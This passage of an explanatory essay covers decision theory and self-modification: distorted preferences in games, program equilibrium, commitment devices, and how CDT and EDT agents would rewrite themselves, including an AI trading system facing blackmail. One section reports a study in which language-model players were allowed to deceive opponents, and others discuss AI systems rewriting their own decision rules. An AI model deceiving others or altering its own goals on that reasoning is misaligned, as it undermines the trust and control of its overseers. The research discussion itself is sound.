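B is a distortion that may depend on what both players do, and τ is its degree. When τ = 0, the distortion vanishes and the player maximizes its true payoff. In one family of distortions, for example, B is τ times the other player's payoff, so a positive τ makes the player altruistic and a negative τ makes it spiteful.

Let *x* be player 1's action and *y* player 2's. When player 1 acquires a slight distortion, its true payoff changes at the rate

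(∂Π/∂*x*) × (d*x*/dτ) + (∂Π/∂*y*) × (d*y*/dτ)

The left-hand product is the direct effect. It equals zero at τ = 0 because *x* was already the best reply to *y*, so ∂Π/∂*x* = 0. The right-hand product is the indirect effect. It is nonzero unless a small change in player 2's action has no first-order effect on player 1's payoff, or player 2's action doesn't respond to the distortion. Heifetz and colleagues show that, for almost every combination of payoffs and distortions, a player facing an undistorted opponent gets a higher true payoff with some degree of the distortion than with none.

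They conclude from this that if types with higher true payoffs spread at the expense of the rest, through inheritance or imitation, the population will almost never settle into one where everybody maximizes true payoffs. A slightly distorted type could do better in such a population. They also show that in almost every game of this kind, a player does better by hiring a delegate whose preferences differ somewhat from the player's own. An agent that rewrites its own goals is in the same position as someone choosing a delegate.

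The theorem has several conditions:

- The players choose from a continuous range of actions, and the payoffs and distortions vary smoothly with them.
- The game has an equilibrium (a pair of actions that are best replies to each other) in which neither player randomizes or is at the edge of its range.
- No other equilibrium lies arbitrarily close by. Endlessly repeated games usually fail this condition.
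- The players reach the equilibrium that goes with their perceived payoffs, most simply because each can see the other's preferences.

The theorem guarantees only that some degree of a distortion will help. If a little altruism raises a player's payoff, a little spite will typically lower it. The gain may also be very small, and the theorem does not account for the effort of making the change or the risk of getting it wrong.

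### When both sides change

So far firm 1 has changed while its rival stood still. If the rival adds θ (theta) per unit, firm 1's best addition is (1 − θ)/4. When both firms choose in this way, each adds 1/5. Each then produces 2/5, the price falls to 1/5, and each earns 2/25, or 0.08, compared with 1/9 when neither had changed. The table gives firm 1's profit if each firm either maximizes profit or adds 1/5:

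| | Rival maximizes profit | Rival adds 1/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 maximizes profit | 0.111 | 0.071 |
| Firm 1 adds 1/5 | 0.124 | 0.080 |

Each firm earns more by changing, whatever the other does, so both change and both earn less than if neither had. This can happen even if each firm calculates its expected value perfectly. Their customers gain, since the price drops from 1/3 to 1/5.

Mutual change doesn't always hurt. In *What to Maximize If You Must*, the working paper behind the later article, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002) study a family of games in which firm 1 earns (1 − *b*q2 − q1) × q1, up to a choice of units. Here *b* measures how much one firm's output harms the other and lies strictly between −1 and 1. The example above is the limiting case *b* = 1. They prove that selection drives the population to a bias of *b*²/(4 + 2*b* − *b*²), which is positive unless *b* = 0, when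 the firms don't affect each other.

If *b* is −1/2, each firm's output helps the other, as when one makes printers and the other makes ink. The formula gives a bias of 1/11, which raises each firm's profit from 0.444 to about 0.463. Eagerness is still profitable, but here it encourages the other firm to produce more.

### What if others can't see the change?

Suppose firm 1 adds 1/4 per unit but the rival doesn't notice and keeps producing 1/3. Firm 1 bears the direct cost and gets nothing for it, so its profit falls from 1/9 to 1/12. Heifetz and colleagues cite several other models in which maximizing one's true payoff is stable when nobody can observe preferences.

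The working paper finds that the bias shrinks gradually as firms see each other's preferences less often. With *b* = 1, its formula gives a long-run bias of 0.2 if the firms always see each other's preferences, about 0.105 if they see them half the time, and about 0.022 if they see them one time in ten. The 2007 article also finds that the population still doesn't converge to pure profit maximizers if firms always see each other's preferences with a random error of limited size. These results concern one family of games. Heifetz and colleagues could not extend their general theorem to hidden preferences, because games with hidden preferences typically have a continuum of equilibria and the effect of a distortion depends on which one the players are in.

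A firm would do better still if it could fake the change. If firm 1 convinces its rival that it has added 1/4, the rival produces 1/4. Firm 1 then profits most by producing 3/8, which earns it 9/64, or about 0.141, more than the 0.125 it gets from really changing. But the rival can work this out, and if faking costs nothing, the rival will ignore the display.

The economist Robert Frank thought that people have a partial solution to this problem. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) asks whether a purely self-interested person would want a conscience. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but people who are known to blush when they lie gain in situations that require trust. In Frank's model, people acquire tastes that bind them to actions they will later find unattractive, which is the kind of commitment Parfit's traveler needed.

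In Frank's account, as the working paper relates it, bodily signs of emotion such as blushing are credible because they are automatic. People haven't learned to control them because automatic reactions help in emergencies. Somebody who could control them would lie better but would react more slowly to a predator. Heifetz and colleagues model this by subtracting from each player's payoff *c* times the square of the gap between its real bias and the bias it displays. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 1, the population settles at a real bias of about 0.16 and a displayed bias of about 0.20, so everyone exaggerates somewhat, but the display still carries information. As *c* increases, both numbers approach 0.2.

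### Programs that read each other

The theorem doesn't cover games with a short list of actions, the best known of which is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1, so each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

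A little altruism changes nothing here, because defecting is still the player's best action. Enough altruism to make a player always cooperate leaves the player worse off, because a selfish opponent who sees it will still defect. The player needs a disposition to cooperate only with those who will cooperate in return.

Computer programs can have such dispositions if they can read each other. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that receives the other's source code and then picks an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. One example is two copies of CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Each player gets 2, and a player who submitted anything else would get at most 0.

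CliqueBot would defect against a program that differed from it by a single space. DupocBot (for "defect unless proof of cooperation") is more flexible. It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. No program can exploit it, as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough. This is less obvious, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, and both might seem bound to find no proof and defect. The result follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which states that if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the statement that both copies cooperate. If P had a short enough proof, each copy would find one and cooperate, making P true. The system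 can prove this from the code, so by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, it can prove P, and the copies find that proof and cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same argument for FairBot, a similar program with no limit on the length of its proofs.

Being readable makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. To see which outcome a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues matched eight programs against each other and let the more successful ones spread. Every population they simulated from a random starting mix ended in full cooperation.

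They then blurred the programs' view of each other. Each program received only a set of probabilities for which program it was facing, and cooperated if enough of the probability fell on programs it would cooperate with. In one series of runs the programs required 80%. When the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. In the firms' game the benefit of a visible change faded gradually, but here it vanished at a threshold. (Some of the matchups turn on an unsolved problem about the lengths of proofs. If one resolves it the other way, high transparency still brings full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.)

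Duclaux and colleagues also prove a limit that applies whenever each player can swap its program for another that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player likes. Program equilibria without randomizing then yield only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. However much an opponent learns about a program, it makes no difference unless it reveals how the program will act.

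Neural networks are hard for other agents to read. Lin and colleagues note that a network's behavior is spread over millions of numbers that another agent can't interpret, and that very different sets of numbers can produce the same behavior. They propose that agents write their policies as ordinary source code, which a language model can read and respond to with its own code. The method worked in several simple coordination games and in a grid world where agents have to gather food together.

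Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models read such code. They showed the models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Parfit's driver needs to be right only slightly more than half the time, although she also faces travelers who are trying to fool her.

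Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had a language model write programs that played against each other and revise them after each of ten games. Some players had instructions only to maximize their payoff. Cooperative players had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, while deceptive players could deceive wherever it helped. The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate evolution. Both cooperative and deceptive players could form stable populations in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the plain payoff maximizers took over in a more complicated game of collecting coins on a grid.

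A cooperative goal therefore benefited the player in one game but not in the other. Opponents could read a player's program but not the instructions behind it, so a player could benefit from being recognized as cooperative only to the extent that its code showed what it would do. The programs also made less use of each other's code after the first game, as the players came to rely on what had happened in earlier games.

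## Gains from restraining one's later self

An agent can also gain from changing how it will choose even if nobody is watching or predicting it, as long as it foresees that it will later choose badly by its present goals. Strotz (1955) gave an early formal account of this problem in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He asks whether a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time will keep to the plan if they are free to reconsider it. He finds that they usually won't, even if everything turns out as they expected.

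### Present bias

Suppose an agent counts today's value in full and halves all later value. Tomorrow it can do a task that lowers value by 6 that day and raises it by 8 the day after.

| | Cost | Yield | Value of doing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged today | ½ × −6 = −3 | ½ × 8 = 4 | +1 |
| Judged tomorrow | −6 | ½ × 8 = 4 | −2 |

Skipping the task is worth 0 on either day. Today the agent wants to do the task tomorrow, but tomorrow it will skip it, so today it would give up as much as 1 in value for a way to bind itself. By tomorrow it will have learned nothing new and will still halve whatever isn't immediate, but the effort of the task will be immediate and so count in full.

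Discounting at a constant rate doesn't have this effect. If the agent halved values for each day of delay, the task would be worth −3 + 2 = −1 today and −6 + 4 = −2 tomorrow, so the agent would decline it on both days. The value it gives any later plan would exactly double from today to tomorrow, so it would never change its mind. Strotz proved that, among ways of discounting by distance in time, only a constant rate has this property. The agents in the model of Everitt and colleagues discount at a constant rate γ, so they never face the problem. Giving extra weight to a particular date doesn't cause it either. Strotz might value champagne more on September 26 because it is his birthday, but that reason doesn't grow stronger as the day approaches.

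Strotz describes two ways to deal with the conflict. One is precommitment, in which people remove their later options or arrange a penalty for misbehaving. His examples include savings plans with poor returns and his own choice to take his salary in twelve installments instead of nine, which meant giving up interest he could have used. The other is consistent planning, in which people reject every plan they would not carry out and choose the best of the rest. In the example, a consistent planner gives up on the task and gets 0.

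According to Strotz, people don't precommit more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. Suppose the agent might be ill tomorrow, in which case the task would cost 14. Judged today, doing it while ill is worth ½ × (−14 + 8) = −3. If the chance of illness is *q*, binding itself to do the task whatever happens is worth (1 − *q*) × 1 − 3*q* = 1 − 4*q*, which falls to zero when *q* is ¼.

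Tomorrow's agent will count the binding as a loss of 2, so it isn't obvious that the agent as a whole gains. Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate, and doubts that there is any neutral way to say what such a person wants. But an agent deciding whether to change itself has to use the goals it has at the time, and by today's goals binding is a gain.

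### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the story of Ulysses to illustrate three ways of planning. Ulysses has to sail past the island of the Sirens, whose song will make him want to stay there forever. He would most like to hear the song without being restrained and then sail home. He could also have his crew tie him to the mast, which would be somewhat humiliating but would get him home.

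A naive chooser assumes that he can follow any path through the decision tree. Naive Ulysses sails unrestrained, intending to continue home, and never leaves the island. A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will want at each later point and works backward, so sophisticated Ulysses has himself tied to the mast. The philosopher Edward McClennen added a third kind, the resolute chooser, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even at points where he would prefer something else.

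In the task example, a naive agent expects to gain 1 but skips the task and gets nothing. A sophisticated agent gains whatever is left of the 1 after paying for the binding. A resolute agent does the task and pays nobody. (Philosophers disagree about whether carrying out a plan one no longer prefers can be rational.)

When could an agent actually be resolute? According to Lotito, in *Resolute Choice in interaction*, McClennen expects it when both the earlier and the later self do better than they would without resolve. The single task fails this test, because tomorrow's agent loses 2 by doing it. But suppose the agent can do such a task on each of ten days, starting today, with the yield always coming a day later. Today's task is worth −6 + 4 = −2 and each later one is worth +1:

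| | Does the nine later tasks | Skips the nine later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Does today's task | 7 | −2 |
| Skips today's task | 9 | 0 |

The agent prefers to skip today's task whatever it will do later. If it reasons this way every day, it gets 0 when it could have had 7. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, describes saving for retirement as a similar Prisoner's Dilemma between a person's selves at different times. Each self wants a comfortable retirement but would like the other selves to do the saving. In the task example, both today's agent and tomorrow's gain from a general policy of doing the tasks, so resolve passes McClennen's test until only three days are left. Andreou suggests that if rational agents can be resolute, paying for a device that penalizes or removes options may be unnecessary.

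### Changing one's mind about a gamble

An agent's attitude to risk can also give it a reason to bind its later self. Independence, one of the axioms behind expected value, requires that an agent that prefers A to B also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B when the gambles are otherwise identical. Many people violate this axiom because they care especially about certainty.

Suppose an agent values a gamble at its average payout, plus $500 if the payout is certain. The agent has a 25% chance of getting to choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. Otherwise it gets nothing.

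| | Valued at the start | Valued once it gets to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to take the $3,000 | 25% of 3,000 = 750 | 3,000 + 500 = 3,500 |
| Plan to take the gamble | 20% of 4,000 = 800 | 80% of 4,000 = 3,200 |

At the start, the agent prefers the plan of gambling, but it can foresee that it would later take the certain $3,000. It would pay up to $50 at the start to bind itself to the gamble, so a sophisticated agent buys the binding if it costs $20. An agent that maximizes average payouts would choose the same gamble without binding itself and end up $20 richer in every outcome.

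The economist Peter Hammond used this kind of result to defend the axioms of expected value. Agents that violate them can end up with a plan worse by their own standards than another available plan. McClennen replied that a resolute agent avoids the loss while keeping its unusual preferences. It takes the gamble and saves the $20. The later self would have preferred the certain $3,000, but both selves are better off than if the agent had bought the binding.

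### Disaster without a change of mind

Eve's preferences, unlike those of Ulysses and the two agents above, don't change over time, yet she still needs to bind herself. In Satan's Apple she ends at −9, when she could have had nearly 1 by stopping at some point.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003), a draft of the paper that introduced the case, considers two versions of it. In one, Eve has to decide about all the pieces at once, and Satan's argument for taking everything fails. Taking any given piece is better than refusing it, whatever she does about the others, but it doesn't follow that she should take them all. That inference works for finite choices. If someone has finitely many outfits and one pair of pants goes best with everything, the best outfit must include those pants. Eve has no best plan, so she can't reason about what it would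 include.

If Eve decides piece by piece, what she should do depends on whether her present choice can influence her later ones. If she is sure that taking the first piece would cause her to take all the others, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should refuse it. If she is sure that she has no such influence, she should take it, and the same goes for every later piece. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality then requires Eve to get herself expelled. Resolving to stop after a million pieces doesn't help her, because the next piece will still be worth taking when Satan offers it.

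To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite series of advisers who care only about her interests. Each sits in a separate cubicle and decides about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect the other advisers' decisions, so he should tell her to take piece 37. Nobody makes a mistake, and Eve is expelled. (An adviser who followed EDT might advise refusing, since this would be evidence that similar advisers were doing the same. Arntzenius and colleagues defend CDT and reject this reasoning.)

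They also give an example with money. Someone will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and offers these bets:

- Bet 1 pays $3 if the first tails comes on toss 1. It costs $1 if tails never comes, which has probability zero.
- Bet 2 costs $4 if the first tails comes on toss 1 and pays $9 if it comes on toss 2.
- Bet 3 costs $10 if the first tails comes on toss 2 and pays $21 if it comes on toss 3.

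The series continues in the same way forever. Bet 2 has an expected value of (½ × −4) + (¼ × 9) = $0.25, bet 3 has an expected value of $0.125, and every later bet is also favorable. The first *n* bets together have an expected value of 2 − 1/2ⁿ dollars. But a person who takes all of them is certain to lose $1, because each win is followed by a loss on the next bet that is one dollar larger. As with the apple, a person who could commit in advance to taking only the first hundred bets would do well.

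Eve's binding has to be extremely reliable. In a footnote, Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with pointing out that even a tiny independent chance of relapse at every piece would ruin her. At one in ten million per piece, she is practically certain to hold out for the next thousand pieces, but over infinitely many she will relapse infinitely often with probability 1.

### Extra options and extra willpower

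Meacham points out that the ability to bind oneself can mean two things. It can mean that the agent has extra options, so that besides its ordinary acts it can choose one that leads directly to the outcome a given plan would have produced. It can also mean that the agent has extra willpower, so that it always carries out its plans.

Willpower gives no advantage to an agent that follows standard decision theory at every step. The agent would carry out a plan that agrees with the theory without willpower, and it can't carry out a conflicting plan without departing from the theory. For example, if Eve uses willpower to stop after 100 pieces, she refuses piece 101, which the theory requires her to take. Meacham concludes that when Arntzenius and colleagues say agents who follow decision theory do better if they can bind themselves, they must mean that these agents do better if they have extra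 options.

To define these options precisely, Meacham starts with a decision tree, which has a decision problem at each branching point. A decision problem consists of the agent's probabilities, utilities and available acts. A comprehensive strategy selects an act for every decision problem. The binding closure of a tree is the same tree with one new act added at every branching point for each comprehensive strategy. Each new act has the same outcome, in all relevant respects, as following the corresponding strategy from that point on.

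In the task example, the closure gives today's agent one act that leads to doing the task, worth 1, and another that leads to skipping it, worth 0. Under standard decision theory, the agent should therefore bind itself to do the task. Meacham also allows partial binding, which settles some later choices and leaves others open. If there is a one in four chance of illness, binding itself to work no matter what is worth 0, but binding itself to work unless it is ill is worth ¾.

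Binding acts in the closure have no drawbacks of their own, but real binding devices usually do. For example, the closure of Ulysses' tree includes an act that takes him past the Sirens and home without humiliation, but in the story he has to be tied to the mast.

An agent that can rewrite itself has extra options in Meacham's sense, because it can choose now to install a procedure that will follow the plan. Arntzenius and colleagues mention a human equivalent, in which a person forms a plan and becomes someone who will follow it without reflecting. They don't consider it irrational to lack this ability, but Meacham still counts Eve's expulsion against standard decision theory.

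### Do people bind themselves well?

Economists have tested many commitment contracts, which restrict or penalize a person's later choices without offering any financial gain. Someone who trusted their later self would have no reason to accept one. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2005) describes a test of one such contract, a savings account in the Philippines that blocked withdrawals until clients reached a date or an amount they had chosen. According to *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018), 28% of people offered the account opened one, and the offer raised savings by 81% on average. But half of the clients deposited nothing after the opening balance, and only six of the 62 who had chosen a target amount reached it within a year.

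Some people will pay for a commitment, as Strotz expected. John also summarizes a trial by the economist Frank Schilbach in which people could choose payments that depended on passing an alcohol test. When this choice cost nothing, 49% made it, and 32% did when it was costly.

John's experiment involved 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines. Everyone received a personal savings plan and an ordinary bank account. A random half could also open an account that committed them to regular deposits, with a penalty they chose themselves if they defaulted. A quarter could instead open an account like the one that Ashraf and colleagues tested, and the remaining quarter were the control group.

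| Offer | Share who accepted | Average effect on bank savings |
|---|---|---|
| Regular deposits with a penalty | 27% | +429 pesos |
| Restricted withdrawals | 42% | +148 pesos |

The effects are average differences between everyone who received the offer, including those who turned it down, and the control group, which saved 27 pesos on average. An extra 429 pesos was worth about three days' wages. Even so, 55% of the people who committed to regular deposits defaulted and paid a penalty, typically about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came right after the account opened, so few of these clients had saved much before defaulting.

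John suggests that many clients knew they had a self-control problem but underestimated it, and so chose penalties that were too small. The agent with the task can make the same mistake. Suppose it expects to multiply later values by 0.7 tomorrow but will actually multiply them by 0.5. It then expects to value the task at −6 + (0.7 × 8) = −0.4, so a penalty of 0.5 for skipping seems large enough. The next day it values the task at −6 + (0.5 × 8) = −2, so it skips the task and pays the penalty. It would have done better with no contract, or with a penalty above 2.

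An agent that expected to have no bias would see no need for a contract. One that knew the full extent of its bias could choose a penalty that works or decline the contract. John's data fit this account. Among people with the same degree of present bias, those who were more aware of it were less likely to sign up, but when they did, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less. The timing of the defaults also suggests that bad luck doesn't explain all of them.

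Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, found evidence that many people accept contracts by mistake. They offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym a minimum number of times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment was chosen by 64% when the minimum was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16. People randomly assigned to the 12-visit condition went 3.51 more times on average.

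But Carrera and colleagues also offered $80 on the condition that people went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, depending on the limit. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less, which makes no sense as self-control. Carrera and colleagues attribute much of this to random error in how people value contracts, since those most prone to error would tend to accept both kinds. They also told some members their own past attendance and that members tended to overestimate their future visits. This made people more aware of their bias but less likely to accept a contract to go more.

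Carrera and colleagues used members' forecasts and actual visits to estimate that the average member multiplied later values by 0.55 but expected to multiply them by 0.84. An agent with these numbers would expect to do the task from the earlier example without help, since −6 + (0.84 × 8) = 0.72. The next day, the agent would skip the task, since −6 + (0.55 × 8) = −1.6.

Carrera and colleagues also estimated the contracts' value to the people who accepted them, without the extra discount for delayed benefits. On average, these people lost the equivalent of $7.91 on the 8-visit contract, $18.69 on the 12-visit contract and $10.51 on the 16-visit contract. A plain payment per visit, offered to everyone and set to raise attendance by the same amount, was more efficient. These losses may be specific to the gym and to these contracts. In a data-entry experiment that Carrera and colleagues cite,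 workers with signs of present bias were more likely to choose commitment, but only after repeated experience with the contracts.

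## What causal and evidential reasoners would turn themselves into

An agent with present bias wants to bind itself because the weight it gives to effort will change overnight. An agent that follows CDT or EDT can also evaluate the same option differently at different times, even if its goals and weights never change, because the counterfactuals it uses can change. It may therefore welcome a change to itself at one moment and refuse the same change later.

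### Before and after the prediction

Suppose an agent expects to face Newcomb's two boxes. The predictor is right 99% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and hasn't examined the agent yet. The agent could bind itself now to take only the opaque box. If it stays free, it will follow CDT when the time comes and take both. Under CDT the two options have these values:

- binding itself to one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000
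- staying free: (0.99 × 1,000) + (0.01 × 1,001,000) = $11,000

Binding before the forecast would influence what the predictor forecasts, so it is worth $979,000 more than not binding. After the predictor has filled the boxes, the agent sees no gain in binding, which would only make it give up the $1,000 in the transparent box. It would now pay up to that much to avoid being bound.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that people who can commit to one box before the prediction should do so. Burgess (2004), which *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) cites on CDT and commitment, divides Newcomb's problem into two stages. Until the predictor has gathered its information, the agent can influence what goes into the box and needs to commit to taking one box. After that, Burgess argues, taking both is rational. The first stage may end long before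 the predictor makes its forecast, since somebody who copies a program's code this year can use it next year to predict what the program will do.

An agent may not know which stage it is in. Weber (2016) studies an agent that is unsure whether it or the predictor moves first, and finds that its choice depends on whether its probability of moving first exceeds a threshold. With the numbers above, binding gains 979,000 × *m* and loses 1,000 × (1 − *m*), where *m* is the chance that the examination is still to come, so binding is worthwhile if *m* is above about 0.1%.

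### The copied agent

Soares and Fallenstein show the same reversal in a case with no predictor. A CDT agent that cares only about its own payoff will play the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

At time 1 the agent can modify itself. At time 2 somebody copies it. At time 3 the agent and its copy can each modify themselves, and at time 4 they play. Both are deterministic and in identical situations, so they always do the same thing.

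At time 1, the agent can see that if it becomes a cooperator, the copying will produce another cooperator and the agent will get 2. If it stays as it is, the agent and its copy will both follow CDT and defect, and the agent will get 1. The agent turns itself into a cooperator because doing so causes the copy to cooperate too.

Suppose it misses that chance. At time 3 the copy already exists, and neither can affect the other. Let *p* be the probability that the copy cooperates. Becoming a cooperator is worth 2*p*, while defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defection looks better by 1 whatever the copy does, so both refuse to change and each gets 1. The comparison relies on outcomes that can't occur, in which one cooperates and the other defects.

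The agent has the same utility function at both times. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that maximizing expected utility doesn't determine which act is best without a way of constructing counterfactuals. They call the combination of preferences and counterfactuals an optimization target. Under CDT the target changes over time, because at each moment the agent treats everything its present act can't cause as fixed. At time 1 the agent would give up as much as 1 unit to prevent this change.

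Many decision theorists think defecting at time 4 is right. Soares and Fallenstein agree that somebody who could reprogram just one of the two after the copying should make it defect. But Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, considers it crazy to defect against a perfect copy. If the agent wants certain words to appear on its copy's whiteboard, it only has to write them on its own whiteboard. Carlsmith infers that the agent should treat the copy's choice as in some sense under its control, although the agent doesn't cause that choice.

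Carlsmith doesn't think the copy has to be perfect. If the two act alike with probability *m*, cooperators average 2*m* and defectors average *m* + 3(1 − *m*) = 3 − 2*m*, so cooperators do better when *m* is above 75%. At 90%, cooperators average 1.8 and defectors average 1.2. A CDT agent would use these averages at time 1, when its change would carry over to the copy, but not at time 3.

### The successor that CDT would build

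Soares (2014), in *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, claims that any sufficiently powerful agent built to use CDT would soon modify itself to stop using it. What would it use instead? Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself on Monday and will face two separate Newcomb problems on Friday. One predictor examined the agent on Sunday, and the other will examine it on Tuesday. Both are 99% accurate. Let *p* be the probability that Sunday's predictor put a million in its box. On Monday, the agent values three possible successors as follows:

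| Successor's policy | Sunday's predictor | Tuesday's predictor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes each time | 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 | 11,000 | 1,000,000*p* + 12,000 |
| Take one box each time | 1,000,000*p* | 990,000 | 1,000,000*p* + 990,000 |
| Take one box only with Tuesday's predictor | 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000*p* + 991,000 |

Whatever *p* is, the agent does best to build a successor that takes one box with Tuesday's predictor and both with Sunday's. In general, the successor takes account of predictions based on information gathered after the change and ignores correlations that formed earlier. People who work on these problems often call this successor "son of CDT". According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online reference work, any agents it builds will keep the same cut-off date. It has no reason to change the date, because its goal is still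 to do what would have looked best on Monday.

The cut-off applies even if Sunday's predictor foresaw the rewrite. In that case the predictor almost certainly left the box empty, and the successor will average $11,000. An agent disposed to build a successor that takes one box each time would have averaged $990,000. The CDT agent can know this on Monday, but it still uses the same *p* in every row because nothing it does on Monday can change Sunday's prediction.

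A discussion of Carlsmith's essay gives a human example. Alice and Bob, who both believe in CDT, talk about Newcomb's problem and decide during the conversation that they will take one box if they ever face it. By their own reasoning, the decision should cover only predictors who study them after the conversation. If a predictor studied them earlier, they will take both boxes, even if it could foresee how the conversation would end.

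A CDT agent can sometimes get around the cut-off if the predictor makes its forecast by running a detailed simulation of the agent and the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. If it is, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Carlsmith works through a case in which the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, and is 99% confident that both versions will take one box. Under CDT, taking one box is then worth $995,005 and taking both is worth $495,505. But this assumes that the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money. If each version cares only about itself, the simulated one gets nothing either way and the real one prefers both boxes. The argument also doesn't apply to a predictor that uses another method, such as studying people who resemble the agent.

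### Blackmail before and after the cut-off

In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call counterfactual blackmail, an AI system has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who has its source code can predict its behavior perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the system and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the system can stop it only by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the system will pay.

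Once the virus is out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so a system that follows CDT pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A system that was sure to refuse would never face the demand. A CDT agent that sees the danger before the researcher gets its code would therefore bind itself to refuse, and would pay almost $100 million for the ability to do so. Son of CDT would also refuse if the researcher's forecast was based on the successor's own code.

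The retro-blackmail case changes only the timing. The researcher now has the agent's original source code, and the agent has a chance to modify itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows about this chance and uses the original code to work out what the agent will do with it. The agent's possible results, in millions of dollars, are:

| | Researcher forecasts refusal, no virus | Researcher forecasts payment, virus released |
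|---|---|---|
| Agent modifies itself to refuse | 0 | −150 |
| Agent stays as it is | 0 | −100 |

A CDT agent treats the forecast as fixed, because changing its present code has no effect on the old copy. Modifying itself can't help and might cost it an extra $50 million, so it stays as it is. The researcher finds the same reasoning in the old code, releases the virus and collects $100 million. An agent whose original code led it to accept the modification would have lost nothing.

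Soares and Fallenstein add in a footnote that a CDT agent might pay to avoid the repair. If the agent is certain that the researcher has predicted that it will pay, it would give up $49 million to stop somebody from making it refuse. It would then pay the blackmailer too, losing $149 million in all.

Acting early doesn't help, because even long before anybody steals the original code, the agent can reason that a future blackmailer will run a separate instance of it that makes its own choice. Any successor the agent builds will also treat that choice as separate. The agent's designers could have avoided the problem by starting it with a different rule, such as updateless decision theory, under which it would treat the simulated choice and its own as one. Soares and Fallenstein therefore reject the suggestion that designers can leave a capable system to work out decision theory for itself.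 The system has reason to get better at meeting its present target, which isn't a reason to adopt a better one.

A CDT agent has this vulnerability only if the researcher relies on the old code alone. If the researcher were also going to inspect the current code before releasing the virus, the modification would influence the forecast, so the agent would modify itself.

### What EDT would change

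An EDT agent doesn't need to bind itself before somebody copies it. At time 3 it takes its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, so it values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 1. It would also accept the repair against retro-blackmail if it didn't yet know whether the virus was out, since accepting would be evidence that the simulated instance had accepted too. Its trouble comes from what it learns, because it pays the blackmailer once it knows that the virus is out.

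Soares and Fallenstein devised evidential blackmail to exploit this weakness. The trading system has invested in a company and assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal there that would cost the system $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and perfectly predicts whether the system would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message in two cases: if there is no scandal and the system would pay, or if there is a scandal and the system would refuse. The message explains this rule and asks for the money.

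A system that follows EDT pays. Given the message, paying means that there is no scandal, so the total loss is $100 million. Refusing means that there is one, so the loss is $150 million. But the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal, and before the message arrives the system can see what its willingness to pay will cost:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
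| System that would pay | Gets the message, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| System that would refuse | No message, loses nothing | Gets the message, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

For an EDT agent, binding itself in advance to refuse to pay is worth $99.6 million, because doing so is not evidence of a scandal. A CDT agent would refuse to pay without binding itself, because paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal.

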